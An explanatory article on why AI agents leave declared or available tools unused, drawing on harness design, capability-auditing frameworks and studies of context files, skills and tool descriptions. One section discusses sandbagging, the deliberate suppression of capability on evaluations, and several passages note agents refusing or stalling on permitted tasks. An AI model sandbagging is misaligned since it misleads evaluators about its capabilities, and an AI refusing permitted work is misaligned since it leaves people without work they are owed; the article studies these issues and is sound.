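# Tools that AI agents have but never use because their instructions leave them out

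## What does it mean for an agent to have a tool it never uses?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are pieces of software the model can call while it works on a task, such as a web search, a customer database or a payment system. An agent can have a working tool and never call it. The model may be too weak to use the tool properly, or the text it works from may omit the tool or list it with no indication of when to use it. In the second case, the agent does the task with whatever else it has.

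An unused tool matters mainly because people infer what an agent can do from its behaviour. A shop whose support agent never issues refunds may conclude that it can't. A laboratory testing whether a model can break into computers may see it leave its tools unused, conclude that it can't, and release it on that basis.

Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that a large language model (LLM) "cannot act; it can only produce text." The software that turns the text into action is the *harness*, which many papers call a "scaffold". Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines an agent harness by four parts: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; some management of what enters and leaves the model's *context*, the text it receives at each step; and at least one control that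 works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Anthropic, for example, describes its coding product Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. An *evaluation harness* is something different, software that runs a system through a set of test tasks and scores the results.

The harness also gives the agent its instructions. The main ones are in the *system prompt*, the standing text that an operator places before any conversation or task. For coding agents, the harness often adds the contents of a *context file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

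### How a tool call works

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a support agent, and its developers have written a function, `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount and refunds the money. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

Before the model can request a refund, the harness has to declare the tool. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists three required fields for a declaration in the company's developer interface: a name, a plain-language description, and a schema of the inputs and their types. The interface then builds one long prompt. It starts with a stock sentence stating that the model has access to a set of tools, followed by formatting rules and the tool definitions. The operator's system prompt comes next, and then the customer's message.

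To issue a refund, the model outputs a structured request containing the name `issue_refund`, the order number and the amount. This request doesn't move any money by itself. The harness checks its permissions and, if they allow the refund, runs the function with the shop's credentials and adds the result to the conversation as text. Then it calls the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or something else stops it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the function's implementation, only the schema and the result.

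So to the model, a tool is a paragraph of text and a format for replying to it. Whether the tool has working code is a separate matter. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, separates the two into different components. A context manager handles what the model receives, including tool descriptions, while an action interface maps the model's outputs to operations that the computer can run. If a developer updates only one of them, the shop ends up with a refund function that its agent has no description of, or an agent with instructions for a function that no longer exists.

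### Where a tool can drop out

A tool passes through six stages before it is useful. It must be *provisioned*, meaning installed, connected and permitted, so that a correct call would work. It must be *declared*. It helps a good deal if it is also *mentioned*, which here means that the instructions, beyond the declaration, name it or explain when to use it. The model must then *choose* it over the alternatives, *call* it with valid inputs and *use the result*.

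| Stage | How it breaks for the refund tool | What the harness's records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioned | The payment credential has expired | A correct refund call, then an error |
| Declared | A configuration slip leaves `issue_refund` out of the prompt | No definition and no call |
| Mentioned | The system prompt covers deliveries and complaints, with nothing on refunds | A definition but no call |
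| Chosen | The instructions cover refunds, but the model opens a ticket for the billing team | A definition, an instruction and a different call |
| Called | The model puts the customer number where the order number belongs | A malformed call, then a rejection |
| Result used | The refund goes through, but the model's reply ignores the confirmation | A successful call |

In every row, the customer can get the same reply, an apology about the kettle and a promise that the billing team will be in touch. Even in the last row, where the money does arrive, nothing in the conversation shows it. In *Lesson 3*, a tutorial on agent tools, Osmani imagines a user asking an agent without access to the bug tracker how many open bugs they have. At best, the agent admits that it has no access, but it may instead make up a number, which can make the failure look like success.

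The mention is the odd one among the stages, because a model can call a declared tool that nobody mentioned. A little arithmetic shows where it comes in. For a provisioned and declared tool, the chance that a run ends with a refund paid and correctly reported is

P(refund) = P(chosen) × P(valid call, if chosen) × P(executed, if valid) × P(result used, if executed).

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the last three factors are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98. If the model chooses the tool in 5% of suitable cases, fewer than 5 customers in 100 get a properly reported refund. If a sentence in the system prompt raised the first factor to 80%, about 74 would get one, with the same model and tool. Perfecting the payment link would change almost nothing. Without a declaration, the first factor is zero and the others hardly matter. These figures don't show how much mentioning a tool in the prompt changes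 real call rates, which has to be measured.

An agent's instructions may not mention a tool even when the agent has everything else it needs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) separates operational knowledge, roughly how to do a task, from the context of the task, and points out that either can fail without the other. An agent can stall for lack of procedural guidance even when its task context is adequate. The support agent may have the order, the photograph of the cracked kettle and the delivery date, but still lack the line that connects a cracked kettle with `issue_refund`.

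### Four kinds of omission

When people say that nobody told the agent about a tool, they may mean any of several situations. These situations have different causes and remedies, and evidence about one does not apply to the others without further argument.

**The harness never declares the tool.** The function exists and the credentials work, but the model never receives the tool's definition, so it can't make a structured call to it. If the model happened to write text that resembled a refund request, the harness wouldn't run it, because its list has no matching tool. The omission can be a bug or a deliberate choice. For example, Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a rule that denies a tool by its bare name removes the tool from the model's context.

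**The harness declares the tool, but the instructions don't mention it.** Here the model can call the tool at every step, and whether it does depends on how it connects the request with the tool's description. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model by default calls a tool when the request maps to the capability in the description and the answer isn't already in context. Osmani warns that a description such as "Looks up information" leads a model to use the tool wrongly or not at all. Weber writes that for correct use, the prompts must describe both when a tool applies and how to call it. A schema covers how to call it, but often the only place to explain when it applies is the description or the system prompt.

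The boundary between declaring a tool and mentioning it is blurry, because both end up as text in one prompt and a full description can serve much the same purpose as an instruction. Anthropic advises writing at least three or four sentences for each tool, including when it should and shouldn't be used, and calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". It gives no measurements for that ranking, so the claim is best read as a vendor's experience. The distinction is still useful because different people usually control the two texts. The tool's author writes the description, often for many customers at once, while the operator who writes the system prompt knows the policies of a particular business, such as a shop that refunds cracked kettles without asking for them back.

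**A general tool can let an agent do things that no text documents.** Suppose the shop's agent also has a *shell*, a tool that runs any command typed into it. The same machine holds a small program for issuing refunds and a file with the key that the program needs. No declaration or instruction mentions either, but the agent can still run the program with a shell command. The harness's list of tools is therefore a poor guide to what such an agent can do. In an example from Anthropic's documentation on permissions, an operator who restricts Claude Code's web-fetching tool has not cut off the network, because an agent with a shell can still fetch any address with `curl`, a standard command-line program. Whether agents go looking for undocumented programs and keys is a separate question.

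**The model at first receives only the label of a skill.** A *skill* is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how an agent loads the name and short description of every installed skill into its system prompt at startup. The full instructions stay in a file that the model opens if it judges the skill relevant, and that file may refer to further files the model can open. This makes the prompt much shorter when an agent has many skills, but the model has to decide which ones to open. Suppose the shop puts its refund procedure into a skill labeled "order adjustments". The agent has to recognize that a cracked kettle may call for an order adjustment and open the file before it can read that cracked goods qualify for a refund. If it never opens the file, the instructions have no effect on it, even though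 a developer who inspects the installation will find them there.

Instructions can also mention a tool that the agent does not have. Suppose the shop withdraws `issue_refund` after a fraud but forgets to edit the system prompt. The agent may then attempt a call that cannot succeed, or promise the customer a refund that it cannot issue. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, includes among the common failures in its guidelines for testers both prompts that give agents wrong information about their tools and agents that try to use unavailable tools. Agents may try this even without a misleading instruction, for instance when an agent in an automated test tries to ask a human for clarification. A partial restriction produces a milder mismatch. If an operator of Claude Code forbids only certain shell commands, such as those that begin with `rm`, the model still sees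 the shell, and the harness blocks the forbidden commands when the model attempts them.

### The effective action space

These cases fit into a series of nested sets. Let W be every action that would work if a correct request for it reached the software behind the harness. For the shop this includes paying refunds, looking up orders and opening tickets. Let X be the part of W for which the model has some means of making the request, whether through a declared tool of its own or through a general one like the shell. Inside X lies the *effective action space*, E: the actions that the agent has a non-negligible chance of taking under the instructions it has been given. In symbols, for instructions I and some small threshold ε,

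E(I) = { a in X : P(the agent takes action a at least once in a run, given I) ≥ ε },

where the runs are of some stated kind of task, since nobody expects refunds from an agent that is answering questions about opening hours. An undeclared refund tool with no shell to reach it by lies in W but outside X. A declared tool that the instructions ignore lies in X, and may or may not lie in E. A tool that the system prompt describes and the shop has withdrawn lies outside all three.

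Declarations and permissions set the limits of W and X. Within those limits, instructions change what falls in E. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code. The harness enforces the permission rules, while text in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md affects what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows. Issuing a refund therefore stays in X whether the instructions forbid it or don't mention it.

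Whether an action's probability is negligible depends on how often the agent runs. An action with a one in a thousand chance per run has about a 5% chance of occurring at least once in a test of 50 independent runs, but is practically certain to occur over 10,000. A tester with a small budget and an operator with a busy website may therefore disagree about whether the same probability is negligible, and both be right for their purposes.

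Training shifts these probabilities too. Anthropic reports that it has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with Anthropic's own definitions of certain common tools, including the shell, and that the model calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Operators could also once force a call to a particular tool by setting a parameter, but several of the newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject that setting with an error. With those models, an operator who wants a tool used has to rely on descriptions and instructions. The documentation suggests lines such as "Use the tools to investigate before responding", which the operator can make stronger or weaker.

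The distinction between a possible call and a probable one is less clear when a mention contains information that a correct call requires. Suppose the payment system accepts only order numbers with a certain prefix, and only the system prompt contains that prefix. An agent without that line could in principle guess the prefix, but in practice it won't. For that tool, leaving out the mention prevents correct calls almost as effectively as leaving out the declaration.

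### Capabilities now and capabilities within reach

Auditors of AI systems met a version of this problem early, because they had to say what a system could do before anyone had connected it to much. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The paper starts from a system's *available affordances*, the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world. It then distinguishes three sets of capabilities, each containing the one before.

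*Contextual capabilities* are the behaviours a system could exhibit with its current affordances in its current surroundings. *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from there. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find an online calculator and use that. *Absolute capabilities* cover everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Web browsing is an absolute capability, but not a contextual one, for a model that can operate a browser but has no internet connection.

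The declared refund tool is one of the support agent's contextual capabilities, whether or not the instructions mention it. The undocumented refund program on the shop's machine is like the calculator: the agent would first have to find it, so it seems most natural to call that refund reachable. If the tool is undeclared and the agent has no way to get to it, the refund is neither contextual nor reachable, although the model's absolute capabilities are unchanged. An auditor who checks only the declared tools, or only watches a few ordinary runs, will miss the refund program.

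Sharkey and colleagues distinguish an agent's capabilities from its *propensities*, which are its tendencies to show one behaviour rather than another. The effective action space roughly concerns propensities, since a tool can be well within an agent's capabilities and have almost no chance of use. Under their framework, however, mentioning a tool in the system prompt can change capabilities too. They count the system prompt as part of the AI system because it can alter what the system is able to do. For example, a model with no ability to carry out cyberattacks may gain some when its system prompt includes the documentation of attack software. By that reasoning, a sentence that only reminds the agent of its refund tool changes a propensity, while a sentence that supplies the missing order prefix changes a capability. Either way, the edited agent is strictly a different system from the one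 an auditor tested, and they suggest that a change of system prompt could be large enough to call for a new audit.

### Under-elicitation, inability, refusal and sandbagging

*Elicitation* means bringing out what a model can do through better prompts, more tools, changes to the harness or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *Under-elicitation* is the shortfall left when testers do too little elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the behaviour "really just a claim about a testing configuration". On this view, a report that the shop's model "cannot handle refunds" needs to include the system prompt and the list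 of tools.

An agent that never refunds anyone could be under-elicited. It could also be unable to do the task, getting the amounts wrong even with the tool and full instructions. It could refuse, saying it will not move money without a human's approval. Or it could be *sandbagging*, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations.

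The obvious test is to add the missing mention of the tool to the instructions and run the agent again. If the agent then issues proper refunds, it can use the tool. If it doesn't, inability is only one possible explanation, because different wording, a better tool description or a little training might have worked. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes the general point that a developer's capability evaluation is a lower bound, because it measures only what the developer's own prompts and scaffold elicited, and someone with a better harness can exceed it.

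METR's guidelines sort such failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures have little to do with underlying ability, and a small fix can correct them across nearly all tasks. One example is an agent not knowing how its own tools work, which a tester can fix by putting the same explanation in every prompt. Another is an agent sticking to a small subset of tools that suits the task badly, such as fetching web pages through the shell when the harness provides a browser. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, and they include lacking hints that only particular tasks require. "Tradeoffs" fall between the two, because a correction that helps on one kind of task may do harm on another. An agent that uses a tool in one place but neglects it in another where it would have helped belongs here. Under this scheme, the tester is responsible for a missing general sentence about refunds, and the omission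 should not lower the model's score. METR presents the categories as informed guesses from experience, which it had not tested experimentally, and distinguishing a general explanation from a task-specific hint will often be a matter of judgement.

Refusals are hard to classify. METR counts them as spurious failures because a little training would probably remove them. That makes sense for a tester who wants to know what someone who stole the model could do with it, but for the shop, a refusal is part of how its agent behaves. Some refusals have the same cause as under-elicited failures, as when a model with a working browser declines a task on the ground that language models cannot use the internet. The model's output reflects a mistake about which tools it has, and a sentence in the prompt may correct it.

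Sandbagging is the hardest explanation to rule out from behaviour alone. On multiple-choice tests, a score well below chance is in theory a sign of it, an idea that *Below-Chance Blindness* takes from clinical tests for feigned impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, give or take four or five. A score of 10 suggests that the person recognised right answers and avoided them. The method has trouble even on these tests, because when the study prompted small language models to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. Tool use has no such baseline. Nobody expects an agent with a dozen tools to call them at random, so never calling a refund tool can't usefully be described as below chance. If the agent starts using the tool once its instructions mention it, that shows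 it already had the ability, but not why it hadn't used the tool before.

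## How much does mentioning a tool change how often it is used?

Coding agents ran a program called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the project's context file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times per task when it didn't. The program installs Python packages and runs Python code with the ones it needs. For tools specific to one project, the averages were 2.5 with a mention and under 0.05 without. These figures are the most direct measurement so far and come from *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the software company LogicStar.ai. At face value, a mention multiplied the use of uv by at least 160 and the use of project-specific tools by at least 50.

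The agents reached these programs through the shell, so uv was not declared as a separate tool. A mention in the context file was often the only text in the prompt that could lead them to it. Mentioning a tool like the shop's `issue_refund` may increase its use less, because the prompt already includes its name and description.

### How the study counted calls

The study covered four pairings of a harness and a model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real software issues from 11 popular Python projects. It also attempted 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. The agents attempted every task once without a context file and once with a model-generated one. They attempted the new tasks a third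 time with the developers' own file.

For tools built into the harness, the researchers counted the names in the logs. Shell commands were harder to classify because one shell tool can run thousands of programs, so another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each command with its output and recorded which program the agent had used. It could record only one program per command, even for `uv run pytest`, where uv starts the test program pytest. An agent that switches from `pytest` to `uv run pytest` may therefore count as having taken up a new tool, although it is running the same tests as before.

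The published figures are also average numbers of calls per run, not *call rates*, the share of runs in which an agent calls a tool at least once. An average of 1.6 could mean that agents used uv once or twice in nearly every run, or that they used it eight times in a fifth of the runs and never in the rest.

### How much of the gap is due to the mention

Developers usually mention uv in a context file because their project uses it. An agent has little reason to run uv in a project that manages its packages another way, whatever the file contains. The same problem affects pytest, which the agents also used almost exclusively when a context file mentioned it. Django, the web framework that supplies more SWE-bench Lite tasks than any other project, has its own test runner, so pytest was not the natural choice on many tasks.

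The researchers also ran the agents in different environments. They used containers with uv installed for the new tasks, but for SWE-bench Lite they used the images supplied with the benchmark, which may have lacked it. In some runs where uv wasn't mentioned, the agents may therefore not have had a working copy of it.

A rough bound suggests that these differences don't explain the whole gap, as long as the group without a mention includes the runs with no context file, which is unclear from the paper. There were about 4,050 runs in total, so an average below 0.01 means fewer than 41 uses of uv in all the runs without a mention. If half of the new tasks came from projects that use uv, those tasks would account for 276 runs without a context file. Even if all the uses fell in those 276 runs, the average there would be at most about 0.15, less than a tenth of 1.6. If the group excludes the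 runs with no context file, the study is mostly comparing different projects, and the ratio of 160 is weak evidence of what a mention does.

Gloaguen and colleagues also compared agents on the same tasks with and without a context file. With the file, the agents used uv and project-specific tools more, ran more tests, and searched, read and wrote more files. Using the same tasks removes the differences between projects, but a context file averages 641 words in the new tasks and changes many things at once.

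The cleanest experiment would delete only the sentence about uv and count the calls to it again. The researchers came close when they had a model remove the whole tooling section from the generated context files and reran GPT-5.2 on both sets of tasks. For those runs, they report how many tasks the agent solved and what it cost, but not how many times it called each tool. So there is good evidence that mentioning a tool increases its use, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

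### More calls without more solved tasks

The extra activity did little for the results. These are the shares of the 138 new tasks that each model solved:

| Model | No context file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Averaged over the four models, the generated files lowered the success rate by about 2 percentage points and the developers' files raised it by 2.4. Neither change was statistically significant. On SWE-bench Lite, the generated files changed the success rate by half a point. Each entry in the table has a standard error of about 4 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of a few points but would have detected a large one.

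The generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Agents took more steps, and GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning text on SWE-bench Lite when it had a generated file. GPT-5.1 mini sometimes ran several commands to find the context file and then read it, occasionally more than once, although the harness had already put its full text in the prompt.

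One reason agents follow the instructions and gain nothing is that uv is rarely essential for fixing a bug. An agent can often install packages another way, and the benchmark scores only whether the finished code passes its tests. Another reason is that much of the information was available elsewhere. When the researchers deleted all the other documentation from the projects, generated context files improved success by 2.7% on average for the three models they tried. Removing only the section on tooling lowered GPT-5.2's success on the new tasks from 68.1% to 63.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

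This limits what an operator can learn from a call count. If an agent has several ways to finish a job, telling it about another may change which tools it uses and how much it costs to run without improving the work. The shop's refund tool is different because the agent has no other way to pay the customer, so a customer who is owed a refund won't get it unless the agent calls the tool.

### A skill that agents left unopened

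Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested a case in which the agent did need the extra information. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026) describes programming tasks that used Next.js 16 features too new to be in the models' training data. Vercel packaged the framework's documentation as a skill that the agent could open at any time, but in 56% of cases the agent never opened it.

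The agent passed 53% of the tasks both without any documentation and with the skill available. Vercel then added an instruction to the context file telling the agent to explore the project and then open the skill before writing code. With this instruction, the agent opened the skill in more than 95% of cases and passed 79% of the tasks.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Vercel wrote "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and tended to copy its patterns without paying enough attention to the project. On one task, it wrote the web page correctly but missed a required change to the configuration file. When it was told to explore the project first, it got both right. The agent opened the same skill under both instructions, so counting calls would not have revealed the problem.

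In the most successful set-up, Vercel dropped the skill and put an 8-kilobyte index of the documentation in the context file, with an instruction to prefer the documentation to remembered knowledge. The index listed where to find each document. The agent passed every task. It no longer had to choose whether to open the skill, because the index was in the prompt at every step, but it still had to open the individual documents. The result therefore shows that Vercel could get around the agent's unreliable choice, and provides less evidence about how to improve that choice.

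Vercel was testing its own framework's documentation, and its post did not name the model or the number of tasks. All the final percentages fit a set of 19 tasks, in which case the pass rates of 53%, 79% and 100% correspond to 10, 15 and 19 passes. That is a small test, though a rise from 10 to 19 would be unlikely to happen by chance. To its credit, Vercel had expected skills to win and published the result when they did not.

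If opening the skill had helped equally in every case, the 44% of cases in which the agent opened it unprompted should have raised the pass rate by about 12 points, or roughly two tasks, but the rate didn't rise at all. With so few tasks, this could reasonably be due to chance. The agent may also have opened the skill mainly on tasks it could already do, or the advice to explore the project first may have caused some of the later gain. The 56% figure may also come from an earlier set of tests, because the post gives it before describing how Vercel removed ambiguous and leaky tasks.

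*I Built a Clinical AI Agent* (Humbert-Droz, 2025) gives another example, this time from a small test with a declared tool. A healthcare agent was supposed to use the tool to check any laboratory values it came across, but did so in only 1 of 9 cases. Humbert-Droz at first suspected a bug in the code. After the system prompt was changed to make the tool mandatory, the agent used it more reliably. Nine cases are too few to estimate the original call rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%.

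Getting an agent to open its instructions helps only if the instructions are good. Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* compared skills with ordinary documentation for building on the company's website platform. On tasks that used Wix's command-line software, agents completed 85% with improved documentation and 78% with skills alone. On tasks that used its web interfaces for programmers, both groups completed 80%. One agent followed a skill's instructions to build a widget with a library that didn't match the rest of the project. It had to start again and used 94% more text than an agent working from the documentation. Wix also found that agents with a skill were less likely to look for a simpler route. Like Vercel, Wix was testing its own material, and it asked the agents to judge whether they had finished the task, so small differences between these percentages don't mean much.

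### How the wording of a declaration changes the choice

Like instructions, the text of a tool's declaration can change an agent's behaviour, even when the tool stays the same. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* by making models choose between two tools that differed only in their descriptions.

Faghih and colleagues started with test cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that pairs each request with one suitable tool. To each case they added a second tool with the same inputs and an edited description. Models can favour whichever tool comes first, so they ran every case in both orders. They defined a tool's *correct usage rate* as the share of cases in which the model calls it at least once with correct inputs and never with incorrect ones.

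The most effective single edit was assertive wording that pushed the model towards the tool. GPT-4.1 used the tool with that wording about seven times as often as the one with the original wording. With several edits combined, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, used the tool more than ten times as often.

The effects of other edits depended more on the model. Claiming that a tool's developers actively maintained it made GPT-4.1 favour the tool but had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B. When Faghih and colleagues extended the tests to 17 models, such claims mainly affected proprietary ones. Mentioning a well-known company or adding numbers to the description had smaller effects. Larger models and models trained to reason before answering were still susceptible. None of these edits improved the tools, and the models could not check the claims.

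These ratios measure how calls are split between competing tools, not how a better description affects whether an agent uses any tool at all. Suppose a model calls one of two identical tools for 90 of 100 requests. At a ratio of 11 to 1, one tool gets about 82 of the calls and the other about 8, but the model still makes 90 calls. If the operator removed the less popular tool, its 8 calls would probably go to the other one.

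Competition between tools does matter in ordinary deployments, though. The shop's agent can respond to a cracked kettle by issuing a refund or by opening a ticket for the billing team. If the ticket tool has a confident, detailed description and the refund tool has a vague one, the agent may keep opening tickets. But the two tools do different things, so the customer's request gives the model some basis for choosing, which the experiment deliberately removed. *BiasBusters* (2026), a study of seven models choosing among equivalent tools, found that the strongest influence was how closely a tool's name, description and inputs matched the user's request. Small changes to descriptions still shifted the choices considerably. For the shop, a description that mentions goods damaged in delivery would probably get the refund tool used more often than one that praises the tool.

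### What developers advise for newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now at least a year old, and developers' advice has changed since. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still recommends explicitly telling the model to use specific tools. For example, if a user asks Claude to suggest changes to code, it may only describe them. It is more likely to edit the file if asked to make the changes.

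In the same guide, Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so a prompt written to overcome an older model's reluctance can make them call tools too often. Anthropic advises replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when..." and removing instructions to use a tool "if in doubt". An operator who measured a sentence's effect on an older model can't assume it will be the same after an upgrade.

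Newer models do not use tools steadily more often than older ones. Anthropic lists when the model calls tools among the behaviours that changed in both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. It also notes that Claude Fable 5.1 may answer from memory without searching at low effort settings, which limit how much work the model puts into a response. If an operator lowers the effort setting to save money, an agent can therefore start using its search tool less, even though its prompt and list of tools have not changed.

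OpenAI's advice also varies by model. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes a model that gathers context thoroughly by default, and suggests lower reasoning effort and clearer limits on exploration for developers who want fewer tangential tool calls. *Using GPT-6.2* warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and offers prompts that tell the model to take authorised steps itself. In the shop, an agent with this habit might recognise that a refund is the right action, offer it to the customer, and end its turn without calling the tool.

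Some developers are also cutting their instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) says the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But Anthropic moved guidance on using tools into the tools' descriptions, which the model still receives, so the result doesn't show that newer models no longer need to be told about their tools. The evaluations also measured success at coding, which barely changed in the ETH Zurich study even as the use of particular tools changed a great deal.

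Instructions can make an agent use a tool less as well as more. For agents that handle payments or customer records, Anthropic recommends a standard system prompt passage that includes a rule against sending payments, even ones a person has approved. Anthropic notes that this rule also forbids calling payment tools that hold each payment for a person's approval, even though the agent has to call the tool before anyone can see the request. It therefore advises operators whose agents are meant to send payments to delete the relevant sentences and have a person approve each call. If the shop pasted in the passage unedited, its agent could have a working refund tool and a system prompt that discusses payments at length, and still never issue a refund.

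## Why do agents pass over tools that are listed for them?

Agents can leave a tool unused even when their prompt lists it and they have been told to look for it. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, measured this with skills. They kept the relevant skills installed for every task and added irrelevant ones to the list. The share of relevant skills that agents opened fell from 73.6% with no irrelevant skills to 27.4% with 1,000, when agents opened no skill in about half of all runs.

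A skill differs slightly from a tool because the agent has to open it first. But in both cases the model has to choose from a list based on short descriptions, usually while working on something else. Most of the evidence on listed but ignored tools comes from skills, calculators and search tools, so applying it to a refund tool requires some extrapolation.

### What happened as the list grew

The tasks came from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies each task with instructions, files, a program that checks the result and a set of relevant skills. One task is to build a cruise control system for a car, and its skills include one on control loops and another on vehicle dynamics. Liu and colleagues used 82 tasks, 26 with one relevant skill and the rest with two to seven. They drew the irrelevant skills from more than 20,000 they had downloaded from a public skill market. Three open-weight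 models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, attempted every task three times at each list size.

The system prompt told the agent "you MUST check if any skill matches the task BEFORE executing commands" and instructed it to use skills instead of writing its own solutions. But the prompt didn't say which skill suited which task, so the agent had to judge that from the skills' names and descriptions alone.

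| Irrelevant skills added | Relevant skills opened | Runs that opened no skill | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

With 1,000 irrelevant skills, GLM-5 opened no skills in 64.9% of its runs, compared with 31.3% for Kimi K2.5. Having to find several skills at once made the problem worse, but the share of relevant skills opened also fell on tasks with only one, from 91.9% to 38.0%.

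When agents missed a relevant skill, they usually went ahead with the task rather than opening the wrong skill. At the largest list size, agents opened an irrelevant skill in only about 7% of runs. In roughly half of those, the agent had picked a close substitute for a skill it missed, such as `pdf-reader` for `pdf`.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 37 of the tasks with three proprietary models, all of which now have successors. The share of relevant skills opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues treat these results as a consistency check because the subset is small. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) also found that agents often failed to open relevant skills they were given directly, and failed more often when the list included distracting ones.

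*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which also used SkillsBench, differs from the study by Liu and colleagues mainly in how many irrelevant skills the agents opened. With 100 skills on the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 opened between 54% and 74% of the relevant ones, which isn't far from the 58% and 52% that Liu and colleagues measured for the same two models with 100 irrelevant skills. But as the list grew from 5 to 100 skills, the share of opened skills that were relevant fell from 29.6% to 3.3% on average. These figures imply that agents opened at least a couple of dozen skills in a typical run, which looks more like a bulk search through the skill files than a choice. Jiang and colleagues ran the models in Google's and OpenAI's own coding harnesses, where such searches may be more common, and counted every skill that an agent accessed.

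### Recognition, distraction and competition with the task

Liu and colleagues tested whether the collapse occurred because the models couldn't tell which of a thousand skills were relevant. They gave the same models the task and the full list, and asked them only to choose up to five skills. With 1,000 irrelevant skills on the list, the models selected 73.9% of the relevant ones. GLM-5 selected 82.5%, although it had opened only 20.9% when it was also doing the task.

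Failure to recognize relevant skills still explains part of the decline. Models asked only to choose skills selected 98.4% of the relevant ones when the list had no irrelevant skills, and their rate also fell by about 25 percentage points as the list grew. Opening a skill also takes a step and fills the context, whereas naming one that might be useful does neither. Even with no irrelevant skills, the share of relevant skills that agents opened while working was 25 points lower than the share they selected when asked. That gap widened to 46 points with 1,000 irrelevant skills, and the widening needs another explanation.

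Liu and colleagues then looked for it with two interventions on a subset of ten tasks. In the first, they replaced the name, description and file location of every irrelevant skill with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. In the second, they left the list unchanged and told the agent to plan which skills to use before starting.

| Set-up on the ten tasks | Relevant skills opened | Runs that opened no skill |
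|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant skills | 73.5% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 irrelevant skills | 18.6% | 62.2% |
| The same, with irrelevant entries masked | 63.9% | 23.6% |
| The same, with an instruction to plan skills first | 44.6% | 15.7% |

Masking recovered 45 of the 55 points lost. The prompt was still about as long as before, so length alone can't be the main cause. Descriptions caused most of the loss. Masking only the descriptions brought the share opened to 63.3%, compared with 43.7% for masking only the names. Liu and colleagues ran these narrower tests just once per task and model.

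This is good causal evidence that the text of the irrelevant entries suppresses the use of relevant ones, but how it does so is less clear. The masked list has a few readable entries among a thousand blanks, so masking removes the distractions and also makes the relevant skills very easy to spot. Padding the list with readable text that couldn't apply to any task would help separate the two effects.

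Telling agents to plan first greatly reduced the number of runs that opened no skills, but agents still missed more than half of the relevant ones. On the cruise control task, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills but opened only the one on control loops, and the run failed. MiniMax M2.5 also failed a task that called for an interactive chart. It wrote a sensible plan that didn't mention skills, and it never opened the relevant one.

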